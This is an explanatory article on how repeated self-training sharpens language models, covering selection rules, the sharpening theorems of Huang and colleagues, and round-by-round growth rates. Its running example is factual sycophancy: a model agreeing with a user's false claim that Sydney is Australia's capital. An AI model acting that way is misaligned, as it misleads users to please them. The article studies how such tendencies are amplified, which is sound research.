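# Sharpening in Repeated Self-Training: How Majority Tendencies Grow and Minority Behaviours Disappear

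## How a model is trained on its own outputs

Self-training means training a language model on text that the model itself wrote. Developers give the model a set of prompts, collect its responses, usually discard some, and train the model on what remains. They can then repeat the cycle with the new model. Self-training appeals to developers because it saves money, since people don't have to write the responses and, in some versions, don't have to grade them either.

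A model has tendencies as well as skills. For example, it may agree with mistaken users slightly more often than it corrects them. If every cycle trains the model on its own outputs, a slight tendency might become fixed, and less common behaviours might disappear. Whether this happens depends on the details of the training procedure.

### Responses as a probability distribution

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word, as Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of his course on training with human feedback. The model computes a probability for every possible next token given the tokens so far, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process until the response is complete. The probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. So for any fixed prompt, a model defines a probability distribution over complete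 responses, most of them very improbable.

Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks how to visit parliament there. Of the thousands of possible replies, some go along with the claim and others point out that the capital is Canberra. The behaviour rate of agreement on that prompt is the total probability of all the replies that go along with the claim. In the running example, the starting model (the model before any self-training) agrees 60% of the time on each prompt where the user states something false, and corrects the user the other 40%. Agreement is the majority behaviour and correction is the minority behaviour.

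It matters that the 60% rate holds on each prompt, not just on average. A different model might always agree on six out of ten such prompts and always make a correction on the other four. Its average rate would also be 60%, but no single prompt would have two behaviours to choose between.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, use the name factual sycophancy for cases where a model endorses a claim because the user seems to hold it, although the model would otherwise treat the claim as false. The 60% is an invented figure, but not an outlandish one. In one of their comparisons, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. (On half of those questions the user's suggestion was correct and the model's first answer wrong, so the figures cover welcome changes of answer as well as unwelcome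 ones.)

A rate that climbs towards certainty is often easier to follow in log-odds than in percentages. The log-odds of a rate p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). An even split has log-odds of 0, a rate of 60% has 0.41, 90% has 2.20 and 99% has 4.60, so the step from 90% to 99% is larger than the step from 60% to 90%. Several selection rules used in self-training simply add to the log-odds or multiply them.

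The mode is the most probable complete response to a prompt, and it may not show the majority behaviour. Suppose the model agrees more often than it corrects, but its agreements are spread over thousands of wordings, none with a probability above 1%. If it words its corrections in much the same way, so that one of them has a probability of 5%, the mode is a correction.

The text a model produces also depends on how the software draws the tokens. The main setting is temperature. The software divides each token's log-probability by the temperature, then converts the results back to probabilities that sum to one. At a temperature of 1, the draws follow the model's own distribution. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 raises the likelier token's probability to 69%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 55%. A second setting, top-p, excludes the least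 likely tokens. At a top-p of 0.95, the software draws only from the smallest set of top tokens that together hold at least 95% of the probability. Both settings act on single tokens, so they affect a whole behaviour, such as agreement, only indirectly.

### One round, step by step

A round is one cycle of generating, selecting and training. *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes the common method. Developers choose the prompts and a way of scoring responses, then draw several responses to each prompt from the current model. They keep the highest-scoring responses and fine-tune the model on them, which means continuing its training on a small, specific dataset.

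In the third step, the best responses can be selected for each prompt or across the whole pool. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Keeping the best response to each prompt gives five responses with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the five best responses overall gives two from the third prompt and none from the fifth, whose best response scored 0.6. If replies to users with false beliefs tend to score poorly whatever they contain, selection across the whole pool will drop them, and the round will include no direct training on the behaviour at issue. Lambert also recommends a control run that keeps responses at random, because without one it is hard to tell whether a change came from the selection or just from more training.

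Best-of-n, the simplest selection rule, draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Used alone, it only selects an answer and doesn't change the model. Fine-tuning the model on the selected responses makes it more likely to produce high-scoring responses itself.

It matters whether the score comes from outside the model or from the model itself. An outside reward, such as a human preference or a check run by a program, does not depend on the probability the model gives to a response. A self-reward comes from the model alone. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) list several self-rewards, including the probability the model gives to the response and the model's verdict when prompted to act as judge. They call training that shifts a model towards the responses with the highest self-reward "sharpening".

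Majority vote is another self-reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as drawing several responses, finding the most frequent final answer, and giving a reward of 1 to every response with that answer and 0 to the others. If five of eight replies agree with the user about Sydney and three correct him, the five get 1 and the three get 0, even though the correct answer is Canberra. The rule requires deciding which replies count as the same answer. That is easy for a number at the end of a mathematics problem, but He and colleagues point out that many general tasks offer nothing comparable. For the Sydney prompt, someone would first have to sort the replies into agreements and corrections.

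Some loops have no scoring step. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) put 3,000 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95. They fine-tuned the model on all 3,000 of its answers, right or wrong, for two epochs. They then repeated the process with the same questions and the resulting model, for five rounds in all. The top-p cut-off is the only part of the loop that treats likely text differently from unlikely text before training begins.

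### Three ways of training on the result

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. It raises the probability of the kept responses, token by token, and does not use the discarded ones. If the fit were perfect, the new model would show a behaviour as often as it appears in the training set. For example, if 75 of 100 kept replies to a prompt expressed agreement, the new model would agree 75% of the time on that prompt. Real fine-tuning only approximates this, because the data are finite and the model generalises from one prompt to another.

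Preference training uses pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Lambert derives in full in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*. For each response, DPO takes the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model in training and its probability under a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage. Training widens the gap between the chosen response's log ratio and the rejected one's, and only this gap affects the loss. Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities of both responses often fall, the rejected one's by more, in which case probability must move to responses that were neither chosen nor rejected.

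In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, each response gets a score, and an update shifts probability towards those that scored well. The updated model then generates the next batch, so a single run contains many small rounds of training on the model's own outputs. Ordinary DPO instead uses a fixed set of response pairs, which an earlier model may have written.

Reinforcement learning of this kind often includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, with a strength usually written β. DPO contains the same trade-off implicitly. With the penalty, the ideal result gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(reward/β). Suppose each agreeing reply gets a reward of 1, each correction gets 0, and β is 1. The odds of agreement start at 1.5 to 1, and training multiplies them by e, about 2.72, which raises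 the agreement rate from 60% to 80%. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.5, the rate rises to 92%. In general, training adds the difference in reward, divided by β, to the log-odds.

Each new round can train either the initial model or the latest one. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) use both approaches in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. In their supervised loop, every round trains the same initial model on text from the latest model, so only the text carries over. In their main DPO loop, every round trains the latest model further, so the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) carry over too.

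### Self-training in current practice

Self-distillation means training a model on its own outputs or those of its direct predecessor. In the purest recent example, *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026), Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple took about 10,000 programming problems and drew one solution to each from the model. They removed only empty responses and one-line stubs, and did not run or check the code. After one round of fine-tuning on these solutions, with carefully chosen sampling temperature and cut-off, Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved 55.3% of the problems in a coding benchmark at the first attempt, up from 42.4%.

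*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) combines the two sources of reward to train a model for agents that act in the physical world. It samples four attempts at each query and keeps those whose final answer passes a correctness check, which is an outside reward. It also favours queries on which the surviving attempts agree, which is a self-reward. Training then restarts from a clean earlier checkpoint, much as it does in Roe and colleagues' supervised loop.

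When a task has no checkable answer, a model can grade its own responses. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek no longer trains separate reward models on large numbers of human judgements for such tasks. Instead, the network that writes the responses also grades them, guided by written rubrics and a small set of human annotations, and reinforcement learning trains it to do both at once. Anthropic described a related practice in January 2026, when it published a new constitution for its Claude models, a document setting out how they should behave. Claude uses the constitution to write and rank responses, and the responses and rankings can both be used to train later Claude models.

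Each of these loops eventually ends. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, a second round of supervised fine-tuning on the best outputs so far, and reinforcement learning again. This is the same pipeline run twice, but it contains far more than two rounds if each update on fresh samples counts as a round.

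### The argument for runaway growth

It is natural to expect such loops to magnify whatever they start with, and parts of the literature encourage the thought. He and colleagues hold that training on self-rewards amplifies a model's existing preferences and does not discover new knowledge. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) credits Ren and colleagues with a proof, under the assumption that models learn from examples in a roughly Bayesian way, that repeated self-training steadily amplifies prior biases. Spelled out for a particular behaviour, the reasoning has four premises:

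1. Selection favours what the model already favours.
2. The behaviour in question is the favourite at the level where selection acts.
3. Each round builds on the last.
4. No outside pressure or chance event reverses the order.

Therefore the behaviour becomes near-certain and its alternatives vanish.

The first premise is about the scoring rule, and "favours" in it means only "gives more probability to". Majority vote is the obvious example, since it rewards replies of the most common kind. A rule that rewarded factual accuracy would differ, because it would reward a correction about Canberra however rare it was.

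The second premise is needed because the same replies can be grouped in more than one way. A rule might compare exact wordings, final answers, or something broader. Agreement holds 60% of the probability when the groups are "agrees" and "corrects", but the most probable exact wording may still be a correction. Agreement may also be too narrow a category. Shapira and colleagues argue that deference to users is one instance of a general tendency to revise answers in response to anything in the prompt, whoever the source. If so, a rule that selects for deference may also select for that general tendency.

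Building on the last round is meant to make gains compound. If one round raises agreement from 60% to 68%, the next should start at 68% and raise it further. For this to happen, the weights, the text or both must carry the gain forward.

The final premise is that neither outside pressure nor chance interferes. Human raters who liked being corrected would be an outside pressure. Chance matters because each round uses a limited number of samples. If a round samples ten replies from a model that agrees 60% of the time, corrections will outnumber agreements about one time in six, and a majority vote would then reward the corrections.

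The conclusion makes two claims, that majority behaviours grow and that minority behaviours disappear, and the first can be true without the second. A behaviour can reach 99% while its alternatives survive at 1% and could grow again if the training changes. The claim that they disappear is stronger, and is close to what researchers call model collapse, the loss of rare content in models trained on generated text. "Amplification" can mean either that more of the replies agree with the user, which the 60% measures, or that the agreeing replies become more effusive. Roe and colleagues measure something closer to the latter by having another model score how strongly each response shows a trait, on a scale from 1 to 100.

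## What sharpening means and what its theory proves

The first premise of the runaway argument is that selection favours what the model is already likely to produce. Huang and colleagues formalised one version of this premise as a set of theorems. They wanted to explain why self-training can improve a model, not how tendencies take over, and their answer describes a model whose probability concentrates on a single response to each prompt.

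### How a model can improve without new information

Several experiments have found that models do better on reasoning tests after training on their own outputs. This seems impossible at first, because the training gives a model no facts from outside. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, implies that processing data can't add information the data did not already contain.

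Huang and colleagues suggest that the information is already in the model but takes a lot of computation to extract. Checking a completed sudoku is much quicker than solving one. Similarly, a language model can quickly compute the probability of any given response, but finding the most probable one is much harder because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token responses.

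Finding a language model's most probable response is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof uses a simple language model in which each token assigns one point of a network to one of two groups. The most probable response is then the division with the most links between the groups, and finding it is a classic NP-hard problem, even though the model can write and score responses quickly. The hardness result covers the worst case, and a real model's most probable response may be easier to find.

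Sharpening searches for high-scoring responses during training, so the finished model gives them directly. *Mind the Gap*, another study of self-improvement, uses a similar idea. It defines a "generation-verification gap" and finds that this gap largely determines how much a model can gain by filtering its own outputs.

### The definition of a sharpened model

The theorems use the simplest self-reward, the logarithm of the probability that the starting model gives to the whole response. A trained model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on at least a fraction 1 − ε of prompts, it gives the starting model's most probable response (the mode) a probability of at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, for example, the trained model must produce the mode at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts. If several responses tie for most probable, their probabilities are added together.

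The mode can be hard to find. Suppose that replies to the user who thinks Sydney is the capital start with either "Sure" (60%) or "Actually" (40%). "Sure" has ten equally likely continuations, so each complete agreeing reply has a probability of 6%. "Actually" has two possible continuations, which give one correction a probability of 36% and the other 4%. The mode is the 36% correction, even though agreement is the majority behaviour.

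Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, would miss the mode here. It would start with "Sure" and end up with one of the 6% replies. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the mode once the mode has more than half the probability. Training therefore only has to push the mode past 50%, not close to 100%, for greedy decoding to find it.

### Training on the most probable of n responses

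The first of their two algorithms is best-of-n followed by supervised fine-tuning, with the starting model's probability as the score.

This works only if the mode turns up among the draws. If the mode has probability p, the chance that all n draws miss it is (1 − p)^n. Ten draws miss a 36% mode about 1% of the time. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% takes about 60 draws for a 5% mode and about 3,000 for a 0.1% mode.

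Huang and colleagues measure coverage with the coverage coefficient, C, which is the average of 1/p over all prompts, where p is the probability of the mode on each prompt. A large C means poor coverage. A few prompts with a low p can dominate the average. If nine prompts have modes at 50% and a tenth has a mode at 0.1%, C is about 102, and the tenth prompt accounts for nearly all of that.

Their main theorem for this algorithm gives a number of responses that is enough to produce an (ε, δ)-sharpened model. Up to a constant, it is

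C · log(|Π|/ρ) · log(1/δ) / (δε²),

where |Π| is the number of different models that training could produce and ρ is the acceptable chance that the whole procedure fails. The formula is the product of two requirements. The number of prompts must be around log(|Π|/ρ)/(δε), so that the model learns a general pattern. The number of draws per prompt must be around C · log(1/δ)/ε. The division by ε is there because C is only an average. At most a fraction ε of prompts can have a 1/p above C/ε, so a number of draws based on C/ε is enough for all the others. Doubling C doubles the total cost, and halving ε quadruples it.

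They also prove that this is close to the best possible. The result covers any method that learns about the starting model only by drawing responses and reading off their probabilities. Intuitively, such a method cannot identify the mode without drawing it. For some families of models, every such method needs at least about C · log|Π| / (ε²(1 + log(C/ε))) responses to get the mode's probability above 50% on all but a fraction ε of prompts. If δ is held constant, this differs from the earlier formula only by logarithmic factors.

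The lower bound applies to methods that use the same number of draws for every prompt. A method that stops early on easy prompts can reduce the 1/ε² to 1/ε.

The theorem also assumes that the network can represent the distribution of the selected responses, which isn't guaranteed. Huang and colleagues construct a simple model with two-token responses in which the mode is unique, but no setting of the parameters gives it more than half the probability.

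### Using probability as the reward

The second algorithm is reinforcement learning with the log-probability as the reward and the starting model as the reference model. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal result is again proportional to p(y) · exp(reward/β), where p(y) is a response's probability under the starting model. When the reward is log p(y), the second factor is

exp(log p(y)/β) = p(y)^(1/β),

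so the trained model's probabilities are proportional to

p(y) · p(y)^(1/β) = p(y)^(1 + 1/β).

Training raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and then rescales them to sum to one. This multiplies the logarithm of the probability ratio between any two responses by 1 + 1/β. When β is 1, training squares the probabilities before rescaling. As β approaches zero, the exponent grows without limit and the probability of the most likely response approaches one.

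Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, point out that other researchers had already been trying to sample from this distribution without training. They also prove that lowering the temperature does not generally produce the distribution, because temperature acts on one token at a time.

In the Sydney example with β = 1, the two corrections get weights of 0.36² = 0.1296 and 0.04² = 0.0016, and the ten agreeing replies get 0.06² = 0.0036 each. After rescaling, agreement falls from 60% to 22%. A temperature of 0.5 also squares probabilities, but does so separately for the first word, which raises agreement from 60% to 69%. Tomihari and Sato show that, in general, raising whole-response probabilities to a power penalises openings that lead to many different continuations.

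The reward-based method works poorly when the two most probable responses are almost equally probable, because their rewards are then almost equal too and training only weakly favours the more probable one. Huang and colleagues therefore add a margin condition, which requires the mode to be at least 1 + γ times as probable as any other response. Making the mode 99 times as probable as the runner-up takes an exponent of about 6.6 (β ≈ 0.18) if it starts out twice as probable, but about 460 (β ≈ 0.002) if it starts out only 1% more probable. Best-of-n avoids this problem, because once it has drawn both responses it picks the more probable one, however small the difference.

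They analyse a DPO-based version of this method, which uses two responses per prompt. The number of samples it needs grows with 1/(γ²δ²ε²) and with a measure of coverage that is at least C. So far, the reward-based method therefore has no advantage.

Sharpening can need far fewer draws when the algorithm explores. Huang and colleagues use XPO, a variant of DPO that draws new responses during training and adds a bonus for trying unfamiliar ones. The number of draws needed then depends on how hard the family of models is to explore, rather than on C. In their example, each model scores a response by a weighted sum of d known features. Some of these models give their most likely response a probability that is exponentially small in d, so best-of-n would need exponentially many draws. With exploration, the number grows only polynomially, because the algorithm can learn about the scores of some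 responses from the scores of others.

They describe this example as stylised, since anyone who knew the weights could sharpen the model just by scaling them up. But it shows that a response can start out very rare and still become dominant, as long as no other single response is more probable.

### Picking the most probable of 50 responses

Huang and colleagues first tested selection without training. They used seven models, all small or old by current standards: four from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, Mistral-7B, Meta's Llama3.2-3B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The six tasks were school-level maths problems (GSM8K), harder maths problems (MATH), true-or-false logic puzzles (ProntoQA), and three sets of college-level multiple-choice questions, in biology, physics and chemistry.

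They drew 50 responses at a temperature of 1 for each of up to 256 questions per task, kept the most probable response to each question, and compared the accuracy of these responses with that of greedy decoding. The table shows the relative change in accuracy, in per cent.

| Model | MATH | GSM8K | ProntoQA | Biology | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-Mini | +0.7 | −2.8 | +17.0 | −4.2 | +4.5 | +3.8 |
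| Phi3.5-Mini | +9.9 | +4.1 | +3.2 | +5.9 | +6.0 | −0.9 |
| Phi3-Small | −0.2 | +4.0 | −6.8 | +1.4 | +0.5 | −9.2 |
| Phi3-Medium | −2.1 | −4.4 | +1.8 | −1.5 | +3.3 | −0.7 |
| Mistral-7B | +26.1 | +10.5 | −1.1 | +11.8 | +28.6 | +10.2 |
| Llama3.2-3B | −7.1 | −2.6 | +3.0 | −14.9 | +126.7 | +6.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | +3.4 | −11.8 | −10.4 | −0.6 | +6.7 | −7.0 |

Accuracy rose in 24 of the 42 combinations and fell in 18, and the median change was a rise of only 1.6%. The largest gain, Llama's 127% on physics, is less impressive because Llama's greedy accuracy there was 14.7%, worse than random guessing among four options. Selection raised it to about 33%. In every combination, selection beat a single response drawn at a temperature of 1, which is an easier comparison than greedy decoding.

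Huang and colleagues give two reasons for the falls. Some models, such as Llama3.2-3B, were so weak at the task that their probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. In other cases, such as GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the rule picked short responses that left out the step-by-step reasoning.

They also tried two other self-rewards, and both did better than the one in the theorems. Dividing the log-probability by the length of the response improved on greedy decoding in 32 of the 42 combinations. Majority vote improved on it in 40, usually by a larger margin, and raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH by 72%.

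The right answer was usually there to be found. On MATH, at least one of the 50 responses was correct for between 82% and 98% of the questions, depending on the model. (The equivalent figures for the true-or-false and multiple-choice tasks mean little, because 50 guesses will nearly always include the right option.)

Huang and colleagues tested training on only four combinations of model and dataset, which they chose because selection had looked promising on them. They fine-tuned each model on the most probable of 50 responses to each prompt, then compared its responses at a temperature of 1 with the starting model's greedy ones. Averaged over three runs, the relative gains were 19.2% on MATH, 12.5% on ProntoQA and 1.8% on GSM8K for Phi3.5-Mini, and 8.9% on MATH for Mistral-7B.

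The figures probably overstate performance, because they come from the best checkpoint in each run. The result for Mistral-7B is uncertain, with a margin of plus or minus 5.6 points. Its accuracy dropped sharply at the start, and the model spent about 90% of the training steps recovering. Huang and colleagues attribute this to poorly tuned settings. They did not test the reward-based algorithm.

### Whether the mode is a good response

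The theorems prove that probability will concentrate on the mode, given good enough coverage (or effective exploration) and a flexible enough network, but not that the mode is a good response. Huang and colleagues call this second claim a "tacit assumption" of their approach. To support it, they compared the probabilities of correct and incorrect responses for four model-task pairs. Correct responses tended to have higher probabilities, though the difference was least clear on ProntoQA.

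Tomihari and Sato derived the exact condition under which sharpening raises average quality. Here α is the exponent 1 + 1/β, and each response has a quality score from some outside measure, such as correctness. As α rises, the probability of each response changes at a rate equal to that probability times its log p(y) minus the average log p(y). Multiplying this rate by quality and summing over all responses gives the rate at which average quality changes, which equals the covariance between quality and log-probability. Sharpening therefore helps when more probable responses tend to be better and does harm when they tend to be worse. The covariance changes as α rises, so a model can improve at first and get worse later.

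Tomihari and Sato's experiments fit this. On 500 competition-style maths problems, the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 50.8% correctly with ordinary sampling and 71.4% with sampling aimed at α = 4. They then fine-tuned it on responses sampled this way to 500 other problems, and it reached 64.3% with ordinary sampling. As a control, they applied the same sampling to a network with random weights. The probability of its responses rose, as expected, but its accuracy stayed at zero.

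Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, dispute part of this account. Tomihari and Sato's sampler repeatedly proposes changes to a response and tends to accept those that make it more probable. Talwar and colleagues found that, with a realistic amount of computation, such samplers don't reach their target distribution. They mostly keep the most probable candidates they generate, and a simple variant of best-of-n produced most of the same gains.

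They then trained models to match the intended distribution much more closely. The improvement over a low temperature was noisy and appeared only when the starting model was already reasonably well suited to the task. If they are right, the good results with α = 4 support picking probable responses much more strongly than they support the exact formula.

Training further towards the mode can also do serious damage. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) used reinforcement learning with the starting model's log-probability as the only reward and no penalty for moving away from that model. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 63.5% on a maths benchmark when training stopped at a good moment, but 19.6% at the end of the run. With a reward for correct answers, it scored about 67% at both points.

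The main cause of the collapse was that very short responses have high probabilities. When Mittal and colleagues left the end-of-response token out of the probability calculation, the model still scored 60.0% at the end. A collapse is to be expected when training moves towards the most probable responses and those responses are bad. It doesn't contradict the theorems, which guarantee nothing about accuracy.

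Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation of why models can improve without feedback. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, they argue that methods such as debate search for a set of behaviours, across many contexts, that is easy to compress and whose parts help to predict one another. These methods would therefore favour an answer that fits well with answers to other questions, whereas likelihood sharpening scores each response separately. The paper proves a guarantee about worst-case accuracy but describes its experiments as preliminary. The two theories mostly deal with different methods, so both could be right.

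### One sharpening, and complete responses

The theorems of Huang and colleagues describe a single sharpening of a fixed model. Even during a long run of reinforcement learning, the self-reward comes from the starting model, so the target stays fixed. If a loop recalculated the self-reward after every round, each round would sharpen an already sharpened model. A loop with no scoring step can also make a model more certain of its answers. Sumit and colleagues show that, in theory, training on exact samples from a model's own distribution produces no change on average. But their actual loop steadily concentrated probability, mainly because it trained on each round's answers twice and partly because of the top-p cut-off.

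The theorems are also about complete responses rather than traits such as agreement, so their consequences for a trait depend on whether the mode shows it. On a prompt where sharpening has succeeded, the behaviour rate of agreement is at least 1 − δ if the mode agrees with the user and at most δ if it doesn't. After sharpening, the average rate over all prompts is within ε + δ of the share of prompts on which the mode agrees.

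The model in the running example starts out agreeing 60% of the time on every prompt. If its mode, the most likely single response, is an agreement on 90% of prompts, thorough sharpening raises its average agreement rate to about 90%; if the mode is an agreement on only 30% of prompts, the average falls to about 30%. The starting rate of 60% doesn't affect either result. With δ = 0.1, the other behaviour can keep up to 10% of the probability on a prompt that counts as sharpened, so the definition doesn't require that behaviour to disappear.

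## How fast a tendency grows from round to round

When each round builds on the last, even a weak push towards one behaviour can compound. The speed depends on the selection rule and on what the developers update between rounds.

Short calculations for a single prompt show how fast a tendency grows. They are idealised in that they assume each round draws unlimited samples and training fits the selected responses perfectly. In most of them, the model has only two possible replies to the user who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, one that agrees with him (60%) and one that corrects him (40%). Because each behaviour has only one wording, the mode and the majority behaviour are the same.

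### Four rules on one prompt

**Exact copying.** If the developers train on every reply, with no selection, a perfectly fitted model stays at 60% in every round.

The individual training steps also cancel out on average, as the theory of Sumit and colleagues implies. If the agreement rate is p, training on a reply that agrees raises the log-odds of agreement in proportion to 1 − p, here 0.4, and training on a correction lowers them in proportion to p, here 0.6. Since 60% of replies agree and 40% correct, the average change is proportional to 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.

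*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the number of samples is limited, random error tends to lower a model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. This happens even though the expected probability of each response barely changes.

The **power rule** raises each response's probability to a power α and rescales the results to sum to one. The odds of agreement, p/(1 − p), are also raised to the power α, so the log-odds are multiplied by α. When α is 2, the log-odds double every round, from 0.41 to 0.81, 1.62, 3.24 and 6.49, and the agreement rate rises from 60% to 69%, 84%, 96% and 99.8%.

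Because of the doubling, a tendency that starts much weaker needs only a few more rounds to reach the same level. Agreement passes 99% in the fourth round if it starts at 60%, in the seventh if it starts at 51%, and in the eleventh if it starts at 50.1%.

*Confidence Is All You Need* (Li, Skripkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that would follow this rule if the fit were exact. The method samples responses from the model and weights each one by the probability the model gave it. A response with probability p appears with frequency p and carries weight p, so its total influence is proportional to p². The goal is to maximise the chance that two independent samples are identical, which is highest when one response has all the probability.

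Their actual training changed the model much less than repeated exact fitting would. It took 10 or 20 steps on competition maths questions, with 16 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a separate maths benchmark rose from 51.4% to 72.6%. One variant adds a constant, such as 0.1, to every weight. In the Sydney example, this would lower the first round's result from 69% to 68%. Long responses have probabilities far below 0.1, so the constant would make their weights almost equal. Most of the remaining sharpening would then come from the low sampling temperature.

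**Majority of three.** The developers draw three replies and train on one that gives the majority answer. Agreement is the majority answer if all three replies agree with the user, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The new rate is the sum, 3p² − 2p³. If p is 60%, the new rate is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, or 64.8%.

A majority vote among three replies amplifies a tendency more slowly than the power rule with an exponent of 2. Near an even split, the vote multiplies the distance from 50% by about 1.5 each round, whereas the power rule doubles it. Growth is faster when more replies are counted. With 33 replies, agreement would rise from 60% to about 88% in one round. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when there are two possible answers, the less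 likely one's chance of winning shrinks exponentially with the number of replies.

He et al. saw a similar effect in real training runs. Under majority vote and entropy-based rewards, drawing 16 or more samples per prompt made models converge faster but also collapse sooner. Runs that instead rewarded self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, stayed stable at every sample size but improved little.

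**Best-of-n by likelihood** can raise the probability of a response that starts out rare. Suppose the most likely response has a probability of only 10%. Four draws all miss it with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.66, so one round of best-of-4 raises its probability to 34%.

The next round raises the new chance of a miss to the fourth power again. In general, if p is the mode's starting probability, the chance that round t does not select it is

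(1 − p) to the power nᵗ.

With p = 10% and n = 4, the mode reaches 34%, 81% and 99.9% in three rounds.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) show in *BOND* that, in general, M rounds of best-of-N with a fixed reward are equivalent to drawing N^M responses from the original model and keeping the best. Ten rounds of best-of-2 therefore match a single round of best-of-1,024. This lets developers select very strongly without drawing a large batch of responses to any one prompt.

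The same formula holds if the latest model recalculates the likelihoods each round. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses, and with perfect fitting that ranking never changes, because each round multiplies the probabilities of higher-ranked responses by larger factors.

The table compares all four rules. The first three rows give the agreement rate and the last gives the probability of the mode, all in per cent.

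| Rule | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Power rule, exponent 2 | 60 | 69 | 84 | 96 | 99.8 | >99.9 | >99.9 |
| Majority of three | 60 | 65 | 72 | 80 | 90 | 97 | 99.8 |
| Best-of-4 by likelihood | 10 | 34 | 81 | 99.9 | >99.9 | >99.9 | >99.9 |

The losing behaviour shrinks by a larger factor each round as it gets rarer. Once its rate q is small, its rate in the next round is about q² under the power rule with an exponent of 2, and about 3q² under a majority of three. None of the formulas reaches exactly zero, although a real loop with a limited number of samples can lose a rare response altogether.

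### Starting just below one half

A behaviour that starts slightly behind shrinks under the same rules. Suppose agreement starts at 49% instead of 60%. Under the power rule with an exponent of 2, it falls to 48%, 46%, 42%, 35%, 22% and 7% over the first six rounds, and to 0.6% in the seventh. A majority of three takes 12 rounds to bring it below 1%. Best-of-4 by likelihood cuts it to about 6% in one round, because the agreeing reply is selected only if all four draws produce it.

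When there are two possible replies, the one that is more common at the start eventually wins, and the size of its lead affects only how long that takes. A model that agrees 51% of the time and one that agrees 49% of the time are almost indistinguishable at the start, but after enough rounds they behave in opposite ways.

An average over prompts can hide this completely. Suppose a model agrees 51% of the time on half of its prompts and 49% of the time on the other half, so its average agreement rate is 50%. After ten rounds of the power rule, it would almost always agree on the first half and almost never on the second. The average would still be 50%, even though the model had lost nearly all its variety on every prompt.

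### Refreshed and frozen rewards

In the penalised reinforcement learning that Huang and colleagues analyse, one round with a penalty of strength β raises the starting model's probabilities to the power 1 + 1/β. In a single round, the starting model is both the reference model, which contributes the 1, and the source of the self-reward, which contributes the 1/β.

In a loop, developers can either keep the starting model as the reference model or refresh the reference, which means replacing it with the latest model. They have the same choice for the model that supplies the self-reward. In all four combinations, the result after t rounds is the starting model's distribution raised to some total exponent, but the exponents grow at very different rates.

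If the developers refresh both, each round raises the latest distribution to the power 1 + 1/β. The exponents multiply, so after t rounds the total exponent is (1 + 1/β)ᵗ.

If training refreshes only the reference, each round multiplies the latest probabilities by the same factor, the starting probability raised to the power 1/β. This adds 1/β to the total exponent each round, so the exponent grows linearly and equals 1 + t/β after t rounds.

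If they refresh neither, every round has the same problem and the same solution, so the exponent stays at 1 + 1/β after the first round.

If they refresh only the self-reward, a total exponent of a becomes 1 + a/β in the next round. The 1 comes from the starting model, which is still the reference. When β is greater than 1, the exponent settles where a = 1 + a/β, which gives a = β/(β − 1). With β = 2, it goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and approaches 2. When β is 1 or less, the penalty is too weak to stop the growth, and the exponent rises without limit, by one per round at β = 1 and faster below 1.

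The table gives the agreement rates for β = 2 and a starting rate of 60%.

| Self-reward | Reference | Total exponent after t rounds | Agreement after 4 rounds | Agreement after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refreshed | Refreshed | (1 + 1/β)ᵗ | 89% | >99.9% |
| Frozen | Refreshed | 1 + t/β | 77% | 92% |
| Refreshed | Frozen | Settles at β/(β − 1) if β > 1, otherwise grows without limit | 69% | 69% |
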